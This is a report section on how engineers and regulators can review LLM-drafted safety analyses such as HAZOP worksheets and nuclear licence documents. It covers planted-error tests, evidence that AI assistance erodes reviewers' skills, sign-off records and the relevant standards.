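| Less time per row | Drawings are easier to find | Reviewers skim |

Stein regards a falling modification rate as a possible early sign of automation bias, but the rate should also fall when the drafts get better. Suppose that last year 80 of 200 rows were faulty and reviewers modified 52 of them, or 65%. This year they modified only 26 of 200 rows, and this 13% modification rate could have either cause. If the model made half as many mistakes, 40 rows were faulty and reviewers again found 65% of them, missing 14. If 80 rows were faulty again, reviewers found only half as many as last year and missed 54.

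The team can distinguish the two explanations by planting errors. Reviewers who are as careful as before would again find about 26 of 40, and less careful ones about 13. With 40 planted errors a year, the team couldn't be reasonably sure that a decline wasn't chance unless the count fell from 26 to about 17. If the team can't plant errors, it can have someone reanalyse a random sample of accepted rows from scratch and count the faults. Checking a sample of amended rows would show whether reviewers are correcting dangerous mistakes or only wording.

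The same caution applies to review time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking the work of AI agents. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully change. Engineers at the plant could also be reviewing faster without becoming less accurate, so a manager shouldn't tell them to slow down just because the average has dropped from 6 minutes to 4. A drop in review time on the furnace rows deserves a closer look than a drop on the rows about spoiled batches.

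None of these figures should become a target. If managers want to see amendments, engineers can easily produce them by rewording rows that were already correct. There is also too little data to compare individuals fairly. If six engineers share the worksheet, each sees about seven of the 40 planted errors, and the difference between finding five and three could easily be luck.

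## Keeping reviewers able to do the analysis themselves

Suppose the plant's reviewers find 26 of 40 errors inserted as a test one year and 15 of 40 the next. They may have been tired or rushed, in which case a later deadline would help. But they may also have become worse at hazard analysis because the model now writes most of the worksheets, and more time would not restore that skill.

Deskilling here means that experienced analysts lose the ability to analyse, or newcomers never learn it, because a machine does the work. Even a team of excellent analysts can lose its knowledge of its own plant if none of them works through the analysis.

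### Which faults become harder to find

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of human and AI abilities, cites research on pilots by Casner and colleagues (2014). Automation left the pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If hazard analysts are similar, an engineer who hasn't taken part in a HAZOP for three years would still notice a consequence wrongly listed in the "cause" column, but would be less likely to think of air entering through the condenser vent. Reviewers who are out of practice would therefore mainly overlook missing items and mistakes in long causal chains.

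An engineer who has only reviewed drafts knows what a finished row looks like but has never had to produce one from a drawing. She is likely to accept rows that are plausible but false for the plant under review. She may also accept generic recommendations, because she has never had to come up with better ones.

Loss of system knowledge causes trouble mostly where rows depend on each other. Each row about the furnace might be correct, but the team may not realise that three of them rely on the same temperature sensor. If someone proposes two years later to move that sensor, nobody will know which safeguards the move would affect. A HAZOP course could restore the engineers' general skill, but it wouldn't teach them how this unit behaves.

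### What happened to experienced doctors

A search found no studies comparing safety engineers' skills before and after they started using LLMs. Siddique notes that research on LLM-generated safety artifacts typically measures accuracy. Gangopadhyay and colleagues sort the papers they review by safety task and LLM method, neither of which covers effects on the engineers. The evidence on deskilling therefore comes from other fields.

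The best-known study is of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered four Polish centres that had introduced an AI detector. It compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

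A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload may have lowered detection. He also asks whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, or had only changed their habits.

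The study's own figures add to the doubt. With the detector on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before they had it. That difference could be chance. But a heavier workload or different patients would lower the rates both with and without the detector, whereas deskilling would explain the lower rate with it only if the doctors had lost more than the detector gave them. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter more for cancer, hardly changed.

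In a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the drop as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus on other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. In a reply published with the letter, three of the original researchers call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

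A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. However, the confidence interval allows a drop to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland.

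The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore disappear after people stop using the tool. That would not help engineers who review generated worksheets all year without a break.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. But a letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in examinations without AI than with it. It suggests that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients examined with and without AI may have differed. Still, the HAZOP team should count severe hazards separately, because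 the total it finds could stay the same while the number of severe ones falls.

An online survey of office workers provides some weaker evidence. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. Self-reports from a single survey can't show that anybody lost a skill. But if self-confidence does affect critical thinking, an engineer who loses confidence through lack of practice might also check the model's output less carefully.

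### What happened to people learning a skill

The most useful experiment on learning is a programming trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). In it, 52 programmers completed two short tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

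The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Anthropic, which supported the research through its fellowship programme, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code is wrong. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the mistakes people made without AI and had to fix themselves. Debugging is also the tested skill closest to reviewing a HAZOP row. A junior engineer who writes her own row about the circulation pump may assume the gas valve closes, then discover from the drawing that it opens. If she only reviews a correct row, she never makes that mistake and may not learn to look for it.

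Results varied a lot with how people used the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
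| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the people who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. Still, the table shows that some participants who used AI scored about as well as those without it, or better, which makes it doubtful that every use of AI harms learning.

The session took about an hour, and nobody tested the participants again later. They were new to the library, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which need fewer questions from the user. A tool that turns a drawing into a complete worksheet is closer to such an agent than to the assistant in the experiment.

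### Separating the document from the understanding

Direct evidence that teams lose knowledge of their own systems is even scarcer. In a small preprint study described by Margondai and colleagues, 54 people wrote essays with an LLM, with a search engine or unaided. In the first session, 83% of the LLM users couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Other researchers have published a comment on problems in the study's analysis and reporting. People can also understand an argument without being able to quote it, so the result is at most a hint that an engineer could sign a worksheet and remember little of it.

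Bloomfield presents no measurements but argues from a principle of British nuclear regulation, under which a safety case is a way of showing understanding. He calls the struggle that builds this understanding Type 1 and struggle that is merely inefficient Type 2. He suggests separating document production from essential understanding and measuring how automation affects each.

In the kerosene unit, tracing the effect of a pump failure to the gas valve is Type 1 struggle. Copying equipment numbers into 200 rows is mostly Type 2, and a team could automate it and still learn almost as much about the plant.

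Teams can't always tell in advance which kind of struggle a task involves. Bloomfield himself notes that editorial issues can lead to "Eureka moments". The engineer who fills in the equipment numbers by hand may be the one who notices that three safeguards use the same sensor. If software fills them in instead, the team could partly make up for the loss by having it list all safeguards that share a component, but someone would have to think to ask for that list.

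In one of his own trials, Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into short logical statements, and 36 of them (13%) lost or changed their meaning. For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became just "complexities". He suggests that a claim that is hard to translate is probably complex and needs attention. Reviewers who receive only the finished statements might miss this difficulty, which they would notice if they did the translation themselves.

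In another trial, he asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters in a safety argument. Comparing their answers revealed different assumptions about the scope, which helped his understanding. Neither model found the defeater he considered most important, though they did find its general class. He could recognise this gap because he already had his own view of the project.

### What it costs to stay in practice

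The simplest countermeasure is to write some worksheets without AI. Suppose the team writes one in five by hand, at 40 hours, and the other four take 31 hours each, as in the most favourable of the earlier examples. The average is

(40 + 4 × 31) / 5 ≈ 33 hours

That is about 2 hours more per worksheet than using the model every time, and 7 hours less than writing them all by hand. If the drafts are worse and take 37 hours each, the practice adds only about half an hour per worksheet, because the model then saves little time.

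If a plant analyses one new unit every few years, writing one worksheet in five by hand might mean doing so only once every decade or two, which is too rare to maintain the skill. It would be better to write one fifth of the rows in every worksheet by hand. The team can also use these rows to measure the fault rate of the model's draft, as in the pilot.

People may not follow a rule against using AI. In the first pilot of the programming experiment, 35% of the participants who weren't allowed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The plant could make cheating much harder by doing the manual analysis in a meeting, with the drawing on the table.

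Nobody knows whether one worksheet in five is enough. The Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after the detector arrived, so if their drop was real deskilling, even that much unaided work didn't prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend deliberate practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The team could plant errors in worksheets, have engineers review them without AI, and compare the results over several years.

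The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* already includes requirements for maintaining competence. The society based these requirements on a formal consensus among experts, so they reflect what specialists consider sensible and are not evidence of what works.

Rotating engineers between writing and reviewing spreads the practice more widely. An engineer who reviewed the model's rows on the storage tank last time could write the rows for a similar section this time. If she takes 15 minutes a row instead of the usual 12, a 50-row section takes 2.5 hours longer. Rotation is limited in a team of six specialists, because the electrical engineer can't simply take over the process chemistry.

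Newcomers need to write rows before they see the model's version. For example, a junior engineer could write 20 rows from the drawing at 20 minutes each, then spend two hours with a senior colleague comparing them with the model's rows and discussing the differences. This would take about 11 person-hours. The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend something similar for trainee doctors, with periodic sessions without AI and structured tests of competence, in a letter printed beside the one by van de Sande and colleagues.

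The discussion with the senior engineer is the part managers are most likely to cut, because it adds few rows to the worksheet. But a junior engineer who only compares her rows with the model's may learn the model's mistakes. If she and the model both leave out the air entering the column, she will think her analysis was complete.

Workshops on severe hazards maintain reviewers' knowledge of the system as well as their skill in analysis. A workshop on the 100 rows about the furnace, the hot oil circuit and the column takes 20 hours, or 120 person-hours for six people. If the team already analyses these sections before opening the model's version, it gets this practice without spending extra time. Adding a junior engineer to the meetings takes another 20 person-hours and lets her hear why her colleagues reject a cause, which the finished worksheet rarely records.

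### When losing a skill would be acceptable

Engineers have given up many skills without making plants more dangerous, and few people would want a HAZOP team to practise drawing diagrams by hand. The evidence on older tools is also fairly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. They suggest that generative AI might be different because LLMs also compose the reasoning, whereas calculators took over only the calculation, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support.

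Reviewers can safely lose a skill if they don't need it to find the model's faults. Formatting a worksheet and remembering the list of guide words are examples, because software can check both. Reviewers still need to be able to trace a control loop to recognise a false safeguard.

Designers can make some knowledge less important by adding guards. Bloomfield describes guards that keep a system within safe limits even when people have only limited knowledge of its components. A separate trip that shuts off the gas at a high furnace temperature would protect against many causes of overheating, including some that nobody listed, but not against air in the column. The team would then need to understand the trip very well, but could know a little less about everything that might overheat the furnace.

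Shifting engineers' attention helps only if they have time to use it elsewhere. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps can inspect more of the bowel during the same examination. If the plant shortens the review by every hour the model saves, its engineers practise less without doing anything more useful instead.

People who need the safety knowledge must also be able to use it without the tool in an emergency. In the Science Media Centre comments, Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire warns that clinicians used to AI may perform worse if a cyber-attack suddenly makes it unavailable. A HAZOP can usually wait until the system works again, but if the furnace overheats at night, operators and engineers have to know, without first consulting a model, what the gas valve will do.

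AI could teach newcomers some of this, as the better results in the programming experiment suggest, but the Norwegian trial gives less support. Its seven inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before using AI and 39.5% with it. After the researchers removed the AI, the rate was 36.3%, but when they adjusted for differences between the individual doctors, it was almost no higher than at the start. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The doctors had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which makes any learning hard to attribute to the AI.

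AI could teach hazard analysis only if newcomers attempted the reasoning themselves and the model's explanations were right about both the plant and the method. A model that treats a component failure as an STPA hazard would teach newcomers the same mistake. The team could test whether the teaching works by giving newcomers an unfamiliar drawing to analyse without AI, then comparing the hazards they find with those found by colleagues who learned in the usual way.

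Even if the model became better than the engineers, the plant would still need some people who could do the analysis. The team can estimate how many hazards the model misses only by comparing its drafts with lists that people made independently. If one version of the model does well in that comparison and the engineers lose their skill as a result, they will have no reliable way to test the next version.

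## Signing off and assessing the review

When the plant's engineers finish with the 200 rows, one of them signs the worksheet. An assessor who took no part in the work then decides how far to rely on it. Because a model can fill in every column, the assessor can't tell from a complete worksheet how much of the analysis people did.

Siddique imagines two FMEA tables that look identical. At one company, engineers worked out the failure modes and used AI only for drafting and formatting. At the other, a model proposed the failure modes and engineers accepted them without searching for more. An assessor who has only the tables can't tell how each was produced. The second table may happen to be correct, but it gives much weaker grounds for believing that nothing important is missing.

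### What the signature should attest

An engineer who skimmed the worksheet in an hour could truthfully sign it "reviewed and approved". A more useful sign-off would list the rows the reviewers checked against the drawing, the sections they searched for hazards before opening the draft, and any rows that nobody read. The reviewers can't honestly attest that the worksheet is complete, because nobody can establish that before the plant runs.

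Each specialist could sign for the rows they know best, while the lead engineer signs for how the team divided and carried out the work. Otherwise, the lead engineer's signature covers rows she has to take on trust.

### Siddique's questions for an assessor

Siddique suggests that assessors first ask which workflow the team used for each part of the analysis. "Human in the loop" is too vague an answer, because it describes both a team that analysed the furnace before opening the draft and a team that only read the draft.

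If the model drafted first, the assessor should ask whether it was good enough to do so. Siddique wants evidence that the model finds a large enough share of the hazards on comparable tasks, which means about 84% with the paper's illustrative values and the corrected arithmetic. Consistent answers don't show that a model meets this standard. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues asked an assistant based on GPT-4o three versions of a question about how stress affects the time nuclear operators take to act. The assistant answered each time that stress slows operators down, and never mentioned that acute stress can also speed them up and lead to more errors. The researchers asked all three versions in the same conversation, which may have made the answers more alike, but an assessor who relied on the agreement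 between them would have missed the possibility that operators act too fast.

Siddique's remaining question is where each claim came from. If most failure modes came from the model and people only edited them, the analysis can't be much better than the model. The team has to record the origin of each row while it works, since nobody can reconstruct it from the finished worksheet. Two invented entries show what such a record could contain:

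| | Air enters the cooling column | Storage tank overfills |
|---|---|---|
| First proposed by | Process engineer, before the team opened the draft | Model (version and prompt on file) |
| Checked by | Instrument engineer | Process engineer |
| Checked against | Drawing, revision 7 | Drawing, revision 7 |
| Change | None | Deleted a level alarm from the safeguards |
| Reason | "Vent is open to air and the column draws a vacuum as it cools" | "Drawing has no level alarm" |

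If an engineer rewrites one of the model's rows in her own words, its origin should still be recorded as "model", because the team didn't find that hazard through its own search.

The company fills in this record itself, so the assessor needs a way to test it. A copy of the team's worksheet saved before anyone ran the model is good evidence that the team did its own analysis first, although an engineer could have consulted a chatbot privately. The assessor could also pick ten rows and ask the people named beside them to explain each one from the drawing. At ten minutes a row, this takes less than two hours. An engineer who ticked the row about the circulation pump without working through it will probably struggle to explain why the gas valve opens.

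### What can go wrong in slow reviews

Assessors may use AI themselves. Stein's 2026 paper is about nuclear regulators who read AI-generated summaries, checks and preliminary judgements during reviews that last months or years. He grants that slow review has advantages, such as several layers of reviewers and written reasons that others can challenge. But he expects problems that build up too gradually for a short experiment to detect.

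| Risk | What could happen | Stein's control |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | After months of good results, reviewers treat the tool's silence as evidence that there is no problem | Track how reviewers respond to its output, and plant errors in blind tests |
| Cognitive offloading | Reviewers accept the tool's reading of a submission that is too long to absorb | Link every finding to the requirement, document or fact behind it |
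| Skill loss | Staff can no longer do the checks that the tool does | Carry out selected reviews without AI |
| Diffused responsibility | Each reviewer assumes that somebody else checked | Name the person responsible for each judgement |

Stein also wants tools to display their assumptions and limits prominently. For safety-significant findings, he would have a qualified reviewer make an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output, but only where an undetected error would be serious enough to justify the extra work. The plant's team similarly does its own analysis first for the furnace but not for the storage tank. Managers would have to protect reviewers who disagree with the tool, and auditors would examine people's work as well as the tool's output.

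Stein calls the direct evidence limited, because regulators have barely begun to use AI in this way. His main example of human oversight that had become a formality comes from air defence. In 2003, operators of the Patriot missile system trusted its wrong classifications and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. According to a later analysis, unwarranted trust in the system was to blame, along with training that put too little emphasis on independent verification. The operators had less than a minute to decide, so the case is a poor guide to how people behave when they review documents for months.

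Stein works for the Breakthrough Institute, a policy institute that supports nuclear power, and writes that he wants to direct the adoption of AI rather than slow it. He therefore has no obvious motive to exaggerate the risk. But he infers the risk from other fields and reports no trial of his controls in nuclear review.

### Whether accountability makes people check

The advice to name a responsible person draws on aviation psychology. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students simulated flight tasks and a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. The students made fewer omission and commission errors when held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

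Imposing accountability on professionals was less successful. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried it with trained pilots in airline-type cockpits and found no significant effect on performance. However, according to *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), an earlier summary by the same group, pilots who felt accountable were more likely to verify that the automation was working correctly and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. A company that requires a signature imposes accountability from outside, which had no significant effect on the pilots' performance.

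A second signature may not help either. In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, 144 students flew a simple simulation, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. Their computer aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick drew the same conclusion in the published paper. However, the second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, so the pairs were more like busy colleagues than dedicated checkers. Stein credits the finding that teams did no better than individuals to the accountability paper, but it comes from this separate experiment.

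The same experiment gives a reason to doubt sign-off sheets with a box beside every row. Some students were told to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" on the screen each time. Neither measure had a significant effect. Explaining omission and commission errors to the students beforehand did help. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. If this carries over to HAZOP reviews, a short briefing on automation bias would help engineers reject false safeguards but not find missing hazards.

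Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability and automation. In that research, the experimenter was present as an authority figure, and nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. These gaps matter at the plant, where an engineer may have to answer for her worksheet years later to someone she has never met. Wilkins also cites a review that found accountability most useful when people learn about it before they decide and don't know their audience. The plant could therefore tell its reviewers at the start that an assessor will later choose rows for them to explain.

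### What the rules cover

ISO 26262 requires car makers to carry out confirmation reviews, in which a reviewer judges whether a document such as a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) contributes convincingly to functional safety. A HARA's reviewer must be independent, in management, resources and release authority, of the department that produced it. But a reviewer who meets this requirement can still start by reading the model's table, in which case her judgment is not independent of the draft.

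Under the standard's rules on confidence in software tools, a company also considers whether a tool's errors could affect safety and how confident it is of preventing or detecting them. If that confidence is high, the tool needs no qualification, the standard's term for showing that a tool is fit for its use. A company could argue that an LLM needs no qualification because engineers review all its output. That argument would be hard to defend if the engineers found only 65% of planted errors, but the standard doesn't prescribe a test with planted errors.

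Siddique argues that tool qualification in ISO 26262 and in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, suits tools with deterministic output and ignores how AI affects the people who use it. Annex C of a newer text, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, covers AI-based software tools. Siddique cites the text as a 2026 committee draft, which can still change. According to Siddique, the annex treats AI output as either correct or incorrect, and its assessment depends on whether people can catch the errors. Under that approach, a list that omits a hazard but contains no false entries would count as correct. Siddique also objects that current frameworks assume serial review is the only workflow.

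US nuclear regulations require applicants to give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. The applicant or an authorised officer must also sign a reactor licence application under oath or affirmation. These requirements apply whether a person or a model wrote the text, but they do not specify how much of a draft people must read or in what order.

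A search found no NRC or International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance written specifically for LLM-drafted submissions. In its published answers about AI, the NRC says its preparations include evaluating how existing regulations and guidance apply to AI. According to Stein, the IAEA's 2025 guidance on AI covers human factors, explainability and matching controls to risk. He also points out that the NRC's human-factors guidance is for judging applicants' and plant operators' automation, not for governing the regulator's own reviews.

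NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* pays more attention to how people use a tool, though it is mostly about AI inside NASA's systems. It recommends keeping records of model and prompt versions, and measuring human oversight by how often people override the AI and how long they spend on a task. It also advises against using AI in safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case and risk controls. Override rates are as ambiguous as the plant's amendment rates, so projects would also need to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch.

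### LLM drafts in nuclear licensing

The best-documented case is a US Department of Energy demonstration in March 2026. *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* (Smith, 2026) reports that Gordian, a tool from the start-up Everstar, converted a preliminary safety analysis of a high-temperature gas reactor into a 208-page draft in the form of an NRC licence application. It also listed information that a full application would still need. The department says this took one day, while a team would typically need four to six weeks. *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes the result as chapter 5 of an application and the project as a proof of concept, so the demonstration isn't evidence that an LLM-drafted application can pass an NRC review.

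Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient* reports that a specialist then checked the draft for accuracy, grammar and technical depth and found that it met professional standards. The article doesn't give the length of this check or the number of errors. If the check took 10 minutes a page, one person would need about 35 hours, which would still leave a large saving. But Gordian started from an existing safety analysis, so the demonstration is closer to reformatting a finished HAZOP than to writing one. If the original analysis had missed an accident, a faithful conversion would have missed it too. The department claims that Gordian computes and verifies its outputs instead of inferring them, which might prevent numerical errors but wouldn't add the missing accident.

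Work on real projects is harder to assess. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) quotes Bill Gates, founder of the reactor company TerraPower, as saying that it uses AI to check its plans and designs, and that AI can make paperwork such as NRC permits more efficient. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory, who has built reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate TerraPower's reactor, uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents. He estimates that it gets "between 70 and 90%" of the way and adds that the expert remains responsible. His figure is an impression, not a measured fault rate, and the expert must still find which part of the draft is wrong or missing. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), at the same laboratory, also worked on drafting requests to amend nuclear plant licences in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical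 Specifications*.

In public, the NRC has mostly discussed its own use of AI. In FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, the agency's chief enterprise architect, Nicholas Buggs, says its staff are "always validating" the output. An NRC presentation lists reviewing applications for power increases and licence renewals among the uses of generative AI. Most of the agency's AI projects were still pilots in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). If an applicant drafts with one model and the regulator reviews with a similar one, the two may overlook the same hazard.

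The NRC is also preparing a new AI strategy. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* quotes the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, as saying that AI must not compromise the quality or independence of its decisions. It is uncertain whether the NRC has enough experienced reviewers to ensure this. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. That rule lets applicants reuse data from government reactor programmes. Some commenters feared that it would weaken independent review, and the NRC replied that it would still evaluate every application itself. The comments concerned data reuse, not LLMs, but LLMs could add to the same reviewers' workload if easier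 drafting led applicants to submit more pages.

### A review record for the 200 rows

The plant can put what an assessor needs on one page. All the entries in this example are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Furnace, hot oil circuit and column: the team analysed first, then compared its rows with those of a model that had not seen them. Other sections: the model drafted and the team checked |
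| Origin of rows | The team wrote 100 before opening the draft and took 5 from the model afterwards. The model drafted the other 95, and the team corrected 21 of them |
| Person-hours | 246 planned; 261 spent, including 29 on the planted-error test |
| Rows read in full | All 100 model rows for the other sections, of which the team deleted 5. For the dangerous sections, one engineer sorted the model's 100 rows at a minute each and the team discussed 25 |
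| Rows filtered out | Software set aside 31 of the model's 230 rows; an engineer skimmed them all and restored 1 |
| Search for missing hazards | Dangerous sections: full team analysis. Other sections: none |
| Planted errors | Reviewers found 13 of 20 in the other sections (65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 82%). They also found 26 real faults, so about 14 probably remain |
| Disagreements | Two settled, one open: at full load, could the hot furnace walls damage the oil after the gas has shut off? |
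| Signatory | Name and role, with the rows for which she relied on a named colleague |

The team should agree on the conditions for refusing to sign before the review starts, when nobody is waiting for the signature. The lead engineer refuses if:

- nobody has searched a dangerous section without the draft, or some of its rows in the final worksheet remain unread
- engineers still disagree about a safeguard in a dangerous section
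- management has cut the hours below what the pilot showed to be necessary
- the model, the prompt or the drawing has changed and nobody has rechecked the affected rows
- the person named beside a row can't explain it from the drawing
- a planted error is still in the master copy.

The 14 faults that probably remain meet none of these conditions. The worst accident in those sections is a spoiled batch or a day's lost production, so the lead engineer may accept the faults as long as their number appears above her signature. The open question about the furnace meets one of the conditions, so she sends the worksheet back for the team to establish what happens to the oil at full load.
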